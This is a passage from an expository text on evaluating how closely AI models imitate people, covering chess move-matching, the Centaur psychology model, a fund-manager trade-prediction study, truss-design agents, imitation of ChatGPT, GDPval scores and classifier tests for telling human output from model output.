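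The match rate can also miss large differences in how well a model plays. Allie's developers tested two kinds of search, one that searched the same amount on every move and one that searched more where the model predicted a person would think longer. Both versions matched 55.9% of human moves. In online games against players rated around 2500, the fixed version performed at a rating of 2318 and the adaptive version at 2528. A few moves can decide a chess game but barely affect a match rate averaged over 884,049 positions.

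A model that always plays the move it rates most likely may play better than the people it learned from, because it leaves out mistakes that only a minority of them make in any one position.

### Centaur: predicting choices in psychology experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model meant to predict a much wider range of decisions than chess models do. Marcel Binz and his colleagues fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments range from gambling and learning from rewards to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. The team rewrote every experiment as text so that one model could predict each choice from the instructions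 and earlier trials.

The main measure was log-likelihood, which suits these experiments better than a match rate. If people choose between two slot machines and take the better one 70% of the time, a model that always picks the better machine matches 70% of their choices but misses the exploration that psychologists want to study. A model gets the best log-likelihood by assigning a 30% probability to the other machine.

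Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did, which are mathematical theories that psychologists usually design for one type of task. It also made successful predictions when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, altered its structure or moved to an entirely new domain. These tests matter more than the result on new participants, because a model can predict new participants well by learning what people usually do in an experiment it has already seen.

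Centaur beat the cognitive models, so those models missed some predictable behaviour. Measuring how close Centaur is to the limit set by people's own inconsistency would require a repeat rate for each experiment.

Critics mostly object to what Binz and his colleagues concluded from Centaur's predictions. The team presented the model as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is instead a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it specifies no mechanism that could produce the choices. The paper adds that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including non-human data. If so, a good fit to human choices can't show that the model works the way a person does.

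*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) focuses on the same inference, that a model which reproduces people's behaviour shares their cognitive mechanisms. It accepts that Centaur performs remarkably well on its authors' benchmark and appears to predict some participants' decisions effectively.

In Centaur's favour, the paper reports that fine-tuning made the model's internal representations more aligned with human brain activity. This evidence goes beyond behaviour, but it doesn't establish a shared mechanism, since two systems can represent a task similarly and still use the information differently. The paper also describes Centaur as a tool for guiding the development of theories, and the objections weaken that claim much less. If Centaur predicts a choice that an existing theory gets wrong, psychologists have found something to explain, whether or not Centaur works like a mind.

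One way to test the argument in *Not Even Wrong* would be to fine-tune the same language model on choices from artificial players that follow clearly non-human rules. If the model predicted these players as well as it predicts people, and transferred to new tasks just as easily, its success with people would be little evidence about human cognition.

When the paper came out, Binz said that Centaur "needs to be externally validated by the research community", Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*. The team made the model freely available for this purpose and planned to quadruple the training data and include a wider range of people, because most participants in Psych-101 were educated and from industrialised Western countries.

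## Predicting fund managers' trades, worked from start to finish

American mutual funds have to disclose what they own, so their managers leave a public record of their decisions. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) trained neural networks on these records to predict whether a manager would sell, hold or buy more of each stock over the next quarter. The predictions were right 71% of the time. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published the study as a working paper, without peer review.

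Jonathan Reuter, a finance researcher at Boston College, publicly criticized an earlier draft when he discussed it at an NBER conference in December 2025. His slides, *Discussion of Mimicking Finance* (Reuter, 2025), list his own comments separately from those of ChatGPT and refine.ink, a paid reviewing tool. Cohen and colleagues thank Reuter in the February 2026 version but don't say which changes, if any, they made in response to his comments.

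### From filings to labels

The dataset covers 1,706 actively managed US equity funds from 1990 to 2023. Each of its 5,434,702 records describes one stock in one fund in one quarter. If a fund held *n<sub>t</sub>* shares of a stock at the end of quarter *t*, the label depends on the relative change over the next quarter:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{n_{t+1}-n_t}{n_t+1}$$

A fall of 1% or more counts as a sale, a rise of 1% or more as a purchase, and anything in between as a hold. Going from 10,000 shares to 10,050 is a hold, and going from 10,000 to 10,500 is a purchase. The 1 in the denominator avoids dividing by zero.

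Cohen and colleagues excluded funds with less than seven years of history because they needed that much to train and test a model. Managers in the sample have an average tenure of more than 13 years. Long-serving managers are easier to predict, so 71% may be too high for the industry as a whole.

### The inputs and the network

For each stock, the network receives the fund's past share counts, the size of the position and its rank in the portfolio, along with the company's size, valuation and recent returns. It also receives the fund's returns, the money flowing in and out of the fund, how often similar funds have been buying and selling, interest rates and credit conditions. The researchers lagged all the inputs so that they contained only what was known before the trade.

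The network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design for data that arrive in sequence. It reads eight quarters in order and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each quarter it updates the memory by

$$C_t = f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde C_t$$

where *C̃<sub>t</sub>* is the new information, *f<sub>t</sub>* sets how much of the old memory to keep, *i<sub>t</sub>* sets how much of the new information to add, and ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. If one entry of the memory is 0.8, the network might keep 90% of it and add half of a new value of −0.4, which gives 0.52. Training determines how the network sets these proportions, so it can learn to remember a long run of purchases and forget a single odd quarter.

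After the eighth quarter, the network outputs the probabilities that the manager will sell, hold or buy each stock. Training minimises the log loss on what the manager did, so this is behaviour cloning with a fund manager as the demonstrator.

Cohen and colleagues divided each fund's history into windows of 28 quarters, using the first 20 for training and the last eight for testing. One window uses 2000 to 2004 for training and 2005 to 2006 for testing, and the next starts a quarter later. The 20 training quarters contain only 13 overlapping eight-quarter sequences, which is very little history to learn from, even though each sequence covers many stocks.

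It is also unclear how well the network can follow an individual stock. Its inputs list a fund's holdings from largest to smallest, so the company in twelfth place may change from one quarter to the next. According to Reuter, refine.ink found the description of the inputs ambiguous and asked for clarification. The February version still doesn't fully resolve this.

### What 71% means

The majority baseline, which here always predicts the manager's most common action in the training quarters, scores 52%. The network therefore closes about 40% of the gap between the baseline and perfect prediction:

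$$\frac{71-52}{100-52} \approx 0.40$$

Perfect prediction is probably an impossible standard, but nobody has measured a repeat rate for fund managers.

The network was right less than half the time for only 11% of managers, compared with 44% for the baseline. Accuracy varied little by type of fund. The highest average was 75%, for funds that hold a mix of growth and value stocks in medium-sized companies.

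A tougher baseline would predict that a manager will repeat whatever they did with the same stock last quarter. Many managers build up or run down a position over several quarters, so this rule might beat 52% without any training. Cohen and colleagues don't report such a baseline. Reuter's slides include a related suggestion from ChatGPT to compare the LSTM with other models, and he thought this one seemed legitimate. The February version still tests only the LSTM.

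The 71% also covers only stocks the fund had held throughout the previous eight quarters, so "buy" means adding to a position at least two years old. The score doesn't measure whether the network can predict which new company a manager will pick from the thousands available, and picking new companies is arguably the main skill investors pay for.

### Which managers are harder to predict

Managers are harder to predict when they have more of their own money in the fund, have been there for less time, and run fewer funds. Accuracy is also lower for funds with larger teams, more competition, higher management fees and more frequent trading. Within a portfolio, the largest positions are the hardest to predict. Cohen and colleagues call the 71% a weighted average but don't give the weights. If small positions count as much as large ones, the 71% is higher than it would be if positions were weighted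 by size, because the network does better on small positions, which matter less to the fund.

Most of these differences are small. Accuracy is about 2.4 percentage points higher with ten more years of average tenure, and 0.14 percentage points lower with each additional manager on a team. The result for a fund's age is hard to interpret because the regression also controls for the fund and the quarter, which together determine its age.

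Reuter tried to calculate the size of the effects by multiplying each coefficient by the typical variation in the characteristic. For managers' ownership, this gave a plausible 2.25 points. For fund size, it gave a change of −2,976, though accuracy only runs from 0 to 1. The units must differ somewhere, but the February version has the same coefficient and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### Holds created by missing reports

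Some funds in the data report every quarter and others only twice a year. When a report is missing, Cohen and colleagues carry the last known holdings forward. This is safer than interpolating between two reports, but it can record a hold when the manager traded.

Suppose a fund reports only in June and December. Its March holdings are a copy of December's, so every stock gets a hold label for the first quarter, and all the trades from January to June appear in the second. Half of the fund's labels are holds caused by the reporting schedule. Say the other half are 45% purchases, 35% sales and 20% holds. Always predicting a hold, the majority baseline, scores 60%. A network that has learned nothing about how the manager chooses stocks can score 72.5%, 12.5 points above the baseline, by predicting a hold in the copied quarters and a purchase in the others.

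Some evidence suggests that copied quarters aren't the main source of the result. The US regulator has required quarterly disclosure since 2004, so copied quarters should be rarer after that. If they were the main source of the accuracy, it should have fallen, but Cohen and colleagues found that it stayed around 71% throughout and rose slightly in recent years. This check is indirect, because other changes over the same period, such as the spread of quantitative investing, may have made managers easier to predict.

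The method can also hide real trades. If a stock disappears from a fund's holdings and then returns, the researchers fill the gap for up to six months. A manager who sold the whole position and bought it back within that time would appear to have held it throughout.

Real holds can also make prediction easy, which may partly explain why managers who trade more are harder to predict. Reuter's list of ChatGPT's comments includes the question of how much accuracy comes from not trading. The majority baseline is a partial answer, but the February version doesn't give the share of holds or the accuracy for each label. Those two figures, and a score that excludes all copied quarters, would largely settle the question.

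### Direction is only part of a trade

Unlike a chess move, the label "sell" doesn't fully specify an action. A manager with 10,000 shares who sells 200 gets the same label as one who sells 9,900, so a model copying the manager could match every label and still end up with a very different portfolio. The data also don't show when in the quarter a trade took place, or whether the manager bought a stock in January and sold it in March.

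Reuter considered predicting the direction of trades a necessary first step towards predicting their size and timing, but "not entirely satisfying". He joked that he could predict Cohen's presentation style and ability to publish well without being able to replicate either. Cohen and his colleagues plan to work on the size of trades next, according to a Bloomberg News article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

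Some of the trades the network predicts may result from investors adding money to the fund rather than from the manager's view of a stock. If investors add 5% to a fund and the manager spreads the money in proportion to the existing holdings, every holding grows by 5% and gets a "buy" label. Measuring changes in each stock's share of the portfolio would remove most of this effect.

The experiment is also not a closed-loop trial, because the network's inputs include the manager's real holdings up to the previous quarter. Those holdings reflect the manager's earlier trades, although Cohen and colleagues describe the trades as predictable without the manager making a single one.

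### The link to returns

Cohen and colleagues ranked managers by how predictable their trades were and compared the most predictable fifth with the least predictable fifth. They also compared positions within the same fund, and compared stocks by how predictable the trades of all the funds holding them were.

| Comparison | Least predictable | Most predictable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers: return relative to similar funds, over four quarters | +0.36% | −0.42% | 0.79 |
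| Positions: wrongly against correctly predicted, annualised return | 7.98% | 7.07% | 0.91 |
| Stocks: annualised return in the next quarter | 8.71% | 4.47% | 4.24 |

The gap between managers is 0.23 percentage points after one quarter and grows to a cumulative 0.79 after four. The gap between stocks is much larger, at 4.24 percentage points a year, but it comes from buying one group of stocks and betting against another, which an ordinary mutual fund doesn't do.

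Both gaps remain after adjusting for common sources of return, such as company size and valuation. The gap between managers also remains after controlling for Active Share, which measures how much a fund's holdings differ from its benchmark index. But predictability is a weak guide to choosing a fund. A manager whose trades are 80% predictable instead of 60% can expect a return about 0.2 points lower over the following year, and predictability by itself explains only about 0.5% of the variation in returns between funds.

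The t-statistic of 12.41 overstates how reliable the comparison of positions is. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat a value above about 2 as statistically significant. In the same analysis, the average return on the wrongly predicted positions has a t-statistic of 61.59, while a similar average in the comparison of stocks has a t-statistic of 3.85. The larger t-statistics appear to treat every fund in every quarter as independent evidence, although funds own many of the same stocks and their returns rise and fall together.

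Cohen and colleagues also don't specify whether the returns on positions come from the quarter of the trade or the one after it. If they come from the same quarter, a sudden rise in a stock's price could lead the manager to sell unexpectedly, and the position would look both unpredictable and profitable. They also write in one sentence that the correctly predicted positions did better, but their table shows the reverse.

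### What a copy of the routine would miss

If the gaps are real, a copy that reproduces only a manager's routine trades misses the more profitable part of the job, and its match rate won't show this.

The loss may still be modest. If 71% of positions earn 7.07% and the rest earn 7.98%, the whole portfolio earns about 7.33%. That is 0.26 points more than the predictable part alone, which is less than the sample's average management fee of 0.78%. Nobody could run a copy that held only the predictable part, since it is only clear afterwards which predictions were correct, but the comparison supports Cohen's argument about fees. He told Bloomberg that routine trades can help manage risk or meet withdrawals, but that charging active-management fees for them is hard to justify.

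He also said that the unpredictable trades are where "genuine alpha lives", alpha being return above a benchmark. The data support this claim less well. A network can fail to predict a trade because the manager had a new idea, because the manager acted at random or because the network was too simple. The paper's theory doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because Cohen and colleagues define routine work as whatever their model predicts and assume that skilled managers do more non-routine work.

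In a public lecture, transcribed in Nanyang Business School's *Mimicking Finance* (2026), the moderator asked Cohen whether the unpredictable part might just be random. He replied that harder-to-predict decisions had earned higher risk-adjusted returns over decades. This answers the objection well, because random trades shouldn't beat the market on average. But something other than skill could still make managers both harder to predict and more successful.

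Reuter suggested several possible explanations, including style drift. A fund that drifts into a different style of investing will be harder to predict, and if that style does well, the fund will beat the peers in its old category. He recommended comparing alphas instead of returns relative to similar funds. The February version reports alphas, and the gap between managers stays at about 0.8 points, which makes style drift a less likely explanation.

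Reuter's concern about investors' money is unresolved. Volatile flows may force managers into trades that are predictable and costly, so he proposed testing for skill only on trades the manager was free to make. Cohen and colleagues found that funds were less predictable when they received more money, but they didn't measure volatility or separate forced trades from voluntary ones. Reuter also credits ChatGPT with the broader objection that reverse causality or an omitted variable could explain the link with returns. The added controls narrow the possible explanations, but no test in the February version isolates the effect of skill.

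Fund companies might be able to use managers' stated reasons for each trade to check whether the unpredictable trades that made money were the ones based on research. Reuter pointed out that these companies already have private data on why their managers trade and how those trades perform.

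## Judging designs and written analyses

A fund manager's quarterly decision on a stock fits one of three labels, but two analysts will almost never write the same report on that stock. An analyst who rewrote her own report from scratch would not reproduce it either, so the repeat rate is close to zero. An excellent model would therefore get the same match rate as a useless one.

Engineering drawings have the same problem. A truss is a framework of rods, like those in many bridges. Two engineers designing for the same loads will usually draw different trusses, both of which stand up.

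### Substitutes for an exact match

Suppose an analyst writes, "Profit will rise, so buy the shares." A model can score well on likelihood by giving each word a high probability, given the analyst's preceding words, even if it would not produce the same sentence itself.

Likelihood gives little weight to a report's recommendation because few of the words state it. Suppose a model's log loss on a 1,000-word report averages 2 per word, or 2,000 in total. If the report recommends "buy" and the model gives that word a probability of 1%, the loss on that word is only 4.6. Learning the firm's stock phrases might save 0.1 on every word, or 100 in total. That would reduce the loss more than 20 times as much as learning the recommendation. Likelihood also doesn't show what the model would write by itself, because every prediction starts from the analyst's own words.

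Overlap measures count the words or phrases that a model's text shares with a human reference. If an analyst wrote "Profit will rise, so buy the shares," a model that writes "Profit will fall, so sell the shares" matches five of the seven words but gives the opposite advice. "Earnings should grow; we recommend purchasing stock" is a good paraphrase, yet it matches none. Adding reference reports by other analysts makes a good paraphrase less likely to score zero, but the wrong recommendation still scores well.

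Researchers can also reduce each report to its conclusion, such as buy, hold or sell, and calculate an ordinary match rate. This scores both of those sentences correctly, but it still needs a majority baseline. The match rate also doesn't measure the reasoning, so a report that reaches the analyst's conclusion from invented figures gets full credit.

If the log records each step of the design process, researchers can compare the sequences of steps. A common measure is edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. It can overstate the difference between two designers. If one adds the left rod and then the right, and the other adds the right and then the left, they build identical trusses, but their sequences have an edit distance of 2, the same as two-step sequences with no steps in common. Edit distance can also understate differences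 when the log records only the type of each step. If two designers each add a joint, add a rod and thicken it, their sequences have an edit distance of 0, even if they put the rods in different places.

In a blind expert comparison, a specialist sees two unlabelled pieces of work and chooses the better one. The method needs no reference text and works for reports, drawings and spreadsheets. But it measures the expert's preference, not resemblance to a particular person's work, and polished presentation can influence that preference.

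### Learning truss design from students

*Learning to design from humans* (Raina, McComb and Cagan, 2019) trained a network on the drawings of 48 final-year mechanical engineering students. Working in 16 teams of three, the students had to design a truss that would hold with as little material as possible. They used a program with nine operations, such as adding a joint or thickening a rod, which showed them the truss's mass and its factor of safety, a measure of strength that has to exceed 1 for the truss to hold. The program logged the design after every change, for a total of 12,850 designs.

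The network learned from pictures of these designs, without labels for the operations that produced them. It chose each step as follows.

1. An encoder compressed each of the last five drawings from 5,776 pixels to 512 numbers.
2. A second network used those numbers to predict the next drawing, which a decoder turned back into a picture.
3. Software compared the prediction with the current drawing and marked where material had appeared or disappeared.
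4. Hand-written rules converted the marks into possible operations and applied one of them, favouring the one whose result looked most like the prediction.

Training minimised the squared error between the predicted drawing and the student's next one. The network often suggested several changes at once. Raina and colleagues thought it might have learned an average of several designers, the same failure that put the beam's support in the doorway.

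On held-out sequences, the network got 90% of pixels right. That figure is hard to interpret because one step usually changes only a small part of the drawing. A model that left the drawing unchanged might do almost as well, and the paper doesn't report that baseline.

The main test compared the agents' finished trusses with the students'. Raina and colleagues ran 16 teams of three agents for 250 steps from random starting points. Each agent was a copy of the network with its rules. The agents progressed slowly but steadily, and their average factor of safety eventually passed both 1 and the students' average. Many students struggled to make a truss that would hold.

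The students did better on strength relative to weight, especially early on. Among trusses that would hold, the agents' average stayed close to the students' and finished slightly ahead, but some students reached much higher values than the agents. The agents had no information about mass, which may explain why their trusses tended to be heavy.

The agents did get some help from the task score. Every 48 steps, each team pooled its three designs, and all three agents continued from the best one. Raina and colleagues point out that this accounted for less than 2% of operations, but its effect could be much larger. If each of three independent designs has a 40% chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is 78%. The student teams also shared designs and typically continued from the best, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but it doesn't show how much of the agents' success came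 from imitation. A run without sharing would have helped measure that.

It is also unclear how closely the agents' way of working resembled the students', because the comparison used only strength and weight. Cagan told Carnegie Mellon University, where he works, that the AI was "not just mimicking or regurgitating solutions that already exist", but the paper leaves the novelty of the designs to future experiments.

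Raina, Cagan and McComb (2021) followed this with the Design Strategy Network, which first predicts where in the drawing a designer will work, then assigns a probability to each feasible action there. It predicted the actions of people in a truss study significantly better than single-stage networks did. Predicting actions instead of pictures makes match rate and log loss usable again, at least for single steps.

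Other follow-up work added knowledge that didn't come from the recorded drawings. *Goal-Directed Design Agents* (Raina, Puentes and colleagues) combined the imitation agents with a search that looks one step ahead. *Modeling a Strategic Human Engineering Design Process* (Puentes, Raina and colleagues) added design heuristics (rules of thumb based on experience). These additions make sense if the goal is better trusses, but they make it harder to tell how much the agents learned from people.

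### How copies of ChatGPT impressed their raters

In early 2023, several teams trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed that the models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested those claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better.

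The results were very different on tests with known answers. The imitation models did worse after the training than before it on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions that people can answer from Wikipedia. The table shows how much of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT the training closed on four measures. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Measure | LLaMA | After imitation | ChatGPT | Share of gap closed |
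|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Natural Questions score, broad training | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45% |
| Natural Questions score, targeted training | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |

For the two style measures, the ChatGPT column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which works like a repeat rate for open-ended output. ChatGPT overlaps with itself by only 49.2, so an overlap of 42.5 is not as low as it looks. A study of analysts could make the same comparison by asking a second analyst to write each report.

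Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the imitation models learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. One model answered a technical question with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise, or without time to check, could easily miss the error. Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't solve the problem, since its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings.

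Style is probably easier to learn than facts because it recurs. Thousands of ChatGPT answers contain a list, but perhaps only one mentions a particular song. Training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers like those in Natural Questions improved the score, so imitation can add factual ability in a narrow area. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding conversations.

These models copied another model and were much weaker than current ones. The effect may differ in size for models trained on people's work, but it should occur for the same reason. An analyst's reports also repeat their layout and tone far more often than any one fact, so a model can learn to sound like her before it learns to analyse a company. A current model may already know many of the facts, but it still has to work out which ones matter for a new case.

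The team can test whether the model has learned an analyst's method as well as her style by changing the evidence. For example, they could halve the profits in a company's accounts and have the model write the report again. If the prose is still convincing but the recommendation and the reasons for it stay the same, the model has probably learned only her style.

### Comparing finished work with professionals'

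Expert judges with enough time should be harder to impress with style alone. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark that uses such judges. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished deliverable. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

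One task, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is to make a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The plan must show each musician's microphones, amplifiers and monitors, and number every input and output. Many layouts would be acceptable, but an expert can see whether the drummer's monitor is in the wrong place.

For a public subset of 220 tasks, OpenAI asked other professionals in the same occupation to rank unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI collected three outputs per task from each model and had three people grade each one, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

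In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. It was strongest on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. OpenAI ran the test, and its model came second to a competitor's on the main measure, which is some reassurance that the test wasn't biased in OpenAI's favor.

"Wins or ties" is a generous measure. A model that returned an exact copy of the professional's file should tie every time, scoring 100% on wins or ties and 0% on wins. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard reports the two rates separately.

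Neither percentage measures how bad the losses are. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables and most often rated them acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that could have done serious harm, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, they preferred GPT-5's work, disagreeing with the original grader.

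#### Scores in 2026

By April 2026, the best models were winning or tying most comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version for more demanding work, scored 82.3%.

Differences between scores this high are hard to interpret because the graders don't always agree. In the original study, two human graders agreed 71% of the time. Suppose one deliverable is always truly better and each grader independently picks it with probability *q*. Then

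$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.82$$

Under these assumptions, a model that did better work on every task would win only 82% of comparisons. The real limit is probably higher for a model that is far ahead, since graders should agree more when the difference is obvious. Ties also raise the published figure. But a two-point gap between models that score in the 80s may be weak evidence that one does better work.

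Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, avoids this limit by comparing models with each other. Its version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, uses the public tasks but grades the results automatically, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. It converts the comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

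These ratings are relative to a DeepSeek model fixed at 1600. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 266 points means the judge would prefer Claude's work to that model's about 82% of the time. That lead doesn't show how often the judge would prefer a professional's work to Claude's.

Newer models don't always score higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done less work on each deliverable.

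#### What the tasks leave out

Critics most often say that GDPval's tasks are too tidy. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* argues that their realism is "doubly limited", because the instructions are self-contained and the model has no messy environment to navigate. It contrasts GDPval with the Remote Labor Index, which tests multimedia projects that take people several days. When Epoch compared the two benchmarks, the best scores on the Remote Labor Index were below 5%.

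OpenAI's own experiment supports the criticism. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI also acknowledges that GDPval allows only one attempt, so the benchmark can't test whether a model improves its work over several drafts.

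Presentation may account for part of the scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge work* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 45 to 48% for PDFs, spreadsheets and slides but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5's was 22%. The article attributes Claude's lower plain-text score to the loss of neat formatting, which can earn points even when the content is no better. That is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, so they may be harder for other reasons.

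Patwardhan and colleagues also prompted GPT-5 to check its work, mostly for layout problems. This removed the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, since the prompt also included checks for correctness. The graders could sometimes guess which model's work they were reading, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

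A high win rate doesn't translate directly into time saved. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals. But a professional needed 109 minutes on average to review its work, and would have to redo the task whenever it wasn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that trying GPT-5 first, with its win rate of 39%, would make the professional only 1.12 times as fast overall.

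#### Winning by being different

GDPval's win rate is a task score, even though graders compare the model's work with a person's. Suppose a consultant delivers 30 dense slides and a model delivers eight clear ones. If the graders prefer the eight, the model wins because its work is unlike the consultant's. A model that imitated the consultant perfectly would also deliver 30 dense slides, so the graders would have no reason to prefer its work.

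The scores are also weak evidence of how far imitation can take a model, because developers trained the leading models in other ways too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, credits the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Testing the same model on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning would better show what imitation contributed.

The GDPval method could measure resemblance if OpenAI had a second professional complete each task and changed the question put to graders. Graders would look at the first professional's deliverable and choose whether the model's or the second professional's was more like it. If they chose the model's about half the time, the model's work would resemble the first professional's about as closely as another professional's does.

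## Testing whether model and human can be told apart

A comparison of two reports becomes a discriminator test when graders judge which one a person wrote instead of which is better. The test works for reports and drawings that can't be scored with a match rate, and it can cover a whole morning's decisions at once.

A team could test in four steps whether its invoice model behaves like the clerks it learned from.

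1. Give clerks and the model the same new invoices.
2. Collect equal numbers of outputs from each, and remove clues that have nothing to do with the work, such as file names.
3. Train a discriminator on some of the invoices, with each output labelled "human" or "model".
4. Count how often the discriminator names the right source on the remaining invoices.

If the clerks handled January's invoices and the model handled July's, the discriminator could tell them apart from the dates alone. Equal numbers of human and model examples keep the majority baseline at 50%.

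A useful control is to randomly split the clerks' own outputs into two groups and run the same test on them. If the discriminator can tell the groups apart, the procedure is flawed.

### The best possible accuracy

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a person produces output *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the model does. A judge who knew both would answer "human" whenever *p*(*x*) is larger and "model" otherwise. With equal numbers of each, that judge's accuracy is

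$$\frac12\sum_x \max\big(p(x),q(x)\big) \;=\; \frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{TV}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

The two sides are equal because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them, and *p* and *q* each sum to 1. TV, the total variation distance between the two distributions, is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outputs in common.

In the chess position where players choose A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a model that always plays A differs from them by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so TV is 0.4. A judge can then be right at most 70% of the time, by answering "model" after an A and "human" after a B or C. If the model samples moves at exactly the players' frequencies, no judge can do better than 50%. For the overconfident 78/20/2 model the limit is 59%, although all three models have the same top-choice match rate.

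Longer samples make small differences easier to detect. If people play A 60% of the time, they play it in all of ten independent decisions only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). The best possible judge is therefore 99.7% accurate at telling people from a model that always plays A.

Longer samples can also reveal differences that single decisions don't. The model of two clerks described earlier matches their pooled records perfectly, so nobody can detect it from one invoice. But each clerk makes the same decision ten times in a row, while the model does so in only 35% of ten-decision samples. A judge who sees ten decisions and answers "human" only when all ten are the same is right 83% of the time.

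If a judge is reliably right 60% of the time, the total variation distance (TV) must be at least 0.2, because no judge can beat the best possible accuracy. A score of 50% proves very little, since a better judge might have scored 90%.

### Using a classifier as the judge

In statistics, a two-sample problem is the question of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes how to answer it with a classifier. The test follows the steps above and then calculates how often pure guessing would score at least as well.

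If the model and human outputs come from the same distribution, each test answer has a 50% chance of being right. Accuracy on *n* test outputs then has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). With 200 test outputs, the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points. A score of 58% is 2.3 standard deviations above chance, and guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time.

In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested whether a small neural network could tell apart papers from different research areas at a machine-learning conference. With 138 to 394 test examples, it detected the difference in nearly every trial for all five pairs of areas. When both sets of papers came from the same area, it wrongly detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

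Outputs used to train the classifier can't also be used to test it. A more flexible classifier can find subtler differences, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer outputs for the test. This limits the method when each output is a report that took an analyst three days.

The classifier's most confident correct answers show where the model and the people differ. The difference may be trivial: if the model never makes typing errors, the classifier could identify most of the model's reports without learning anything about the model's analysis. The team can correct the typing errors in both sets of reports and run the test again.

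Accuracy ignores how confident the classifier was. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, a 2019 paper, proposes using its probabilities instead. If *D*(*x*) is the probability that output *x* is human, and the numbers are equal, then

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}$$

For the model that always plays A, a perfect classifier assigns a 37.5% chance that an A came from a human and a 100% chance that a B did. Accuracy counts a correct answer on either move equally, even though a B proves the player is human and an A is only weak evidence for the model. A test that uses the ratio of human to model probability accounts for this difference.

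### Why failing to detect a difference is weak evidence

#### The judge may be poor

*Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken conversation, tested nine AI models as judges and found them much worse than people at telling humans from machines. Several called almost everything human. One of them, Baichuan-Audio, recognised 82% of conversations between two people but only 15% of those with a machine. Given equal numbers of each, it would be right 48% of the time. A team that relied on it would conclude that the machines could not be told apart from people.

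Human judges also need to know the person being imitated. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study, the Individual Turing Test, in which people judged imitations of one person's private messages. The imitations were far more convincing to strangers than to the person's acquaintances. A team testing a model of a particular analyst should therefore use judges who have worked with her.

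#### The test may be small

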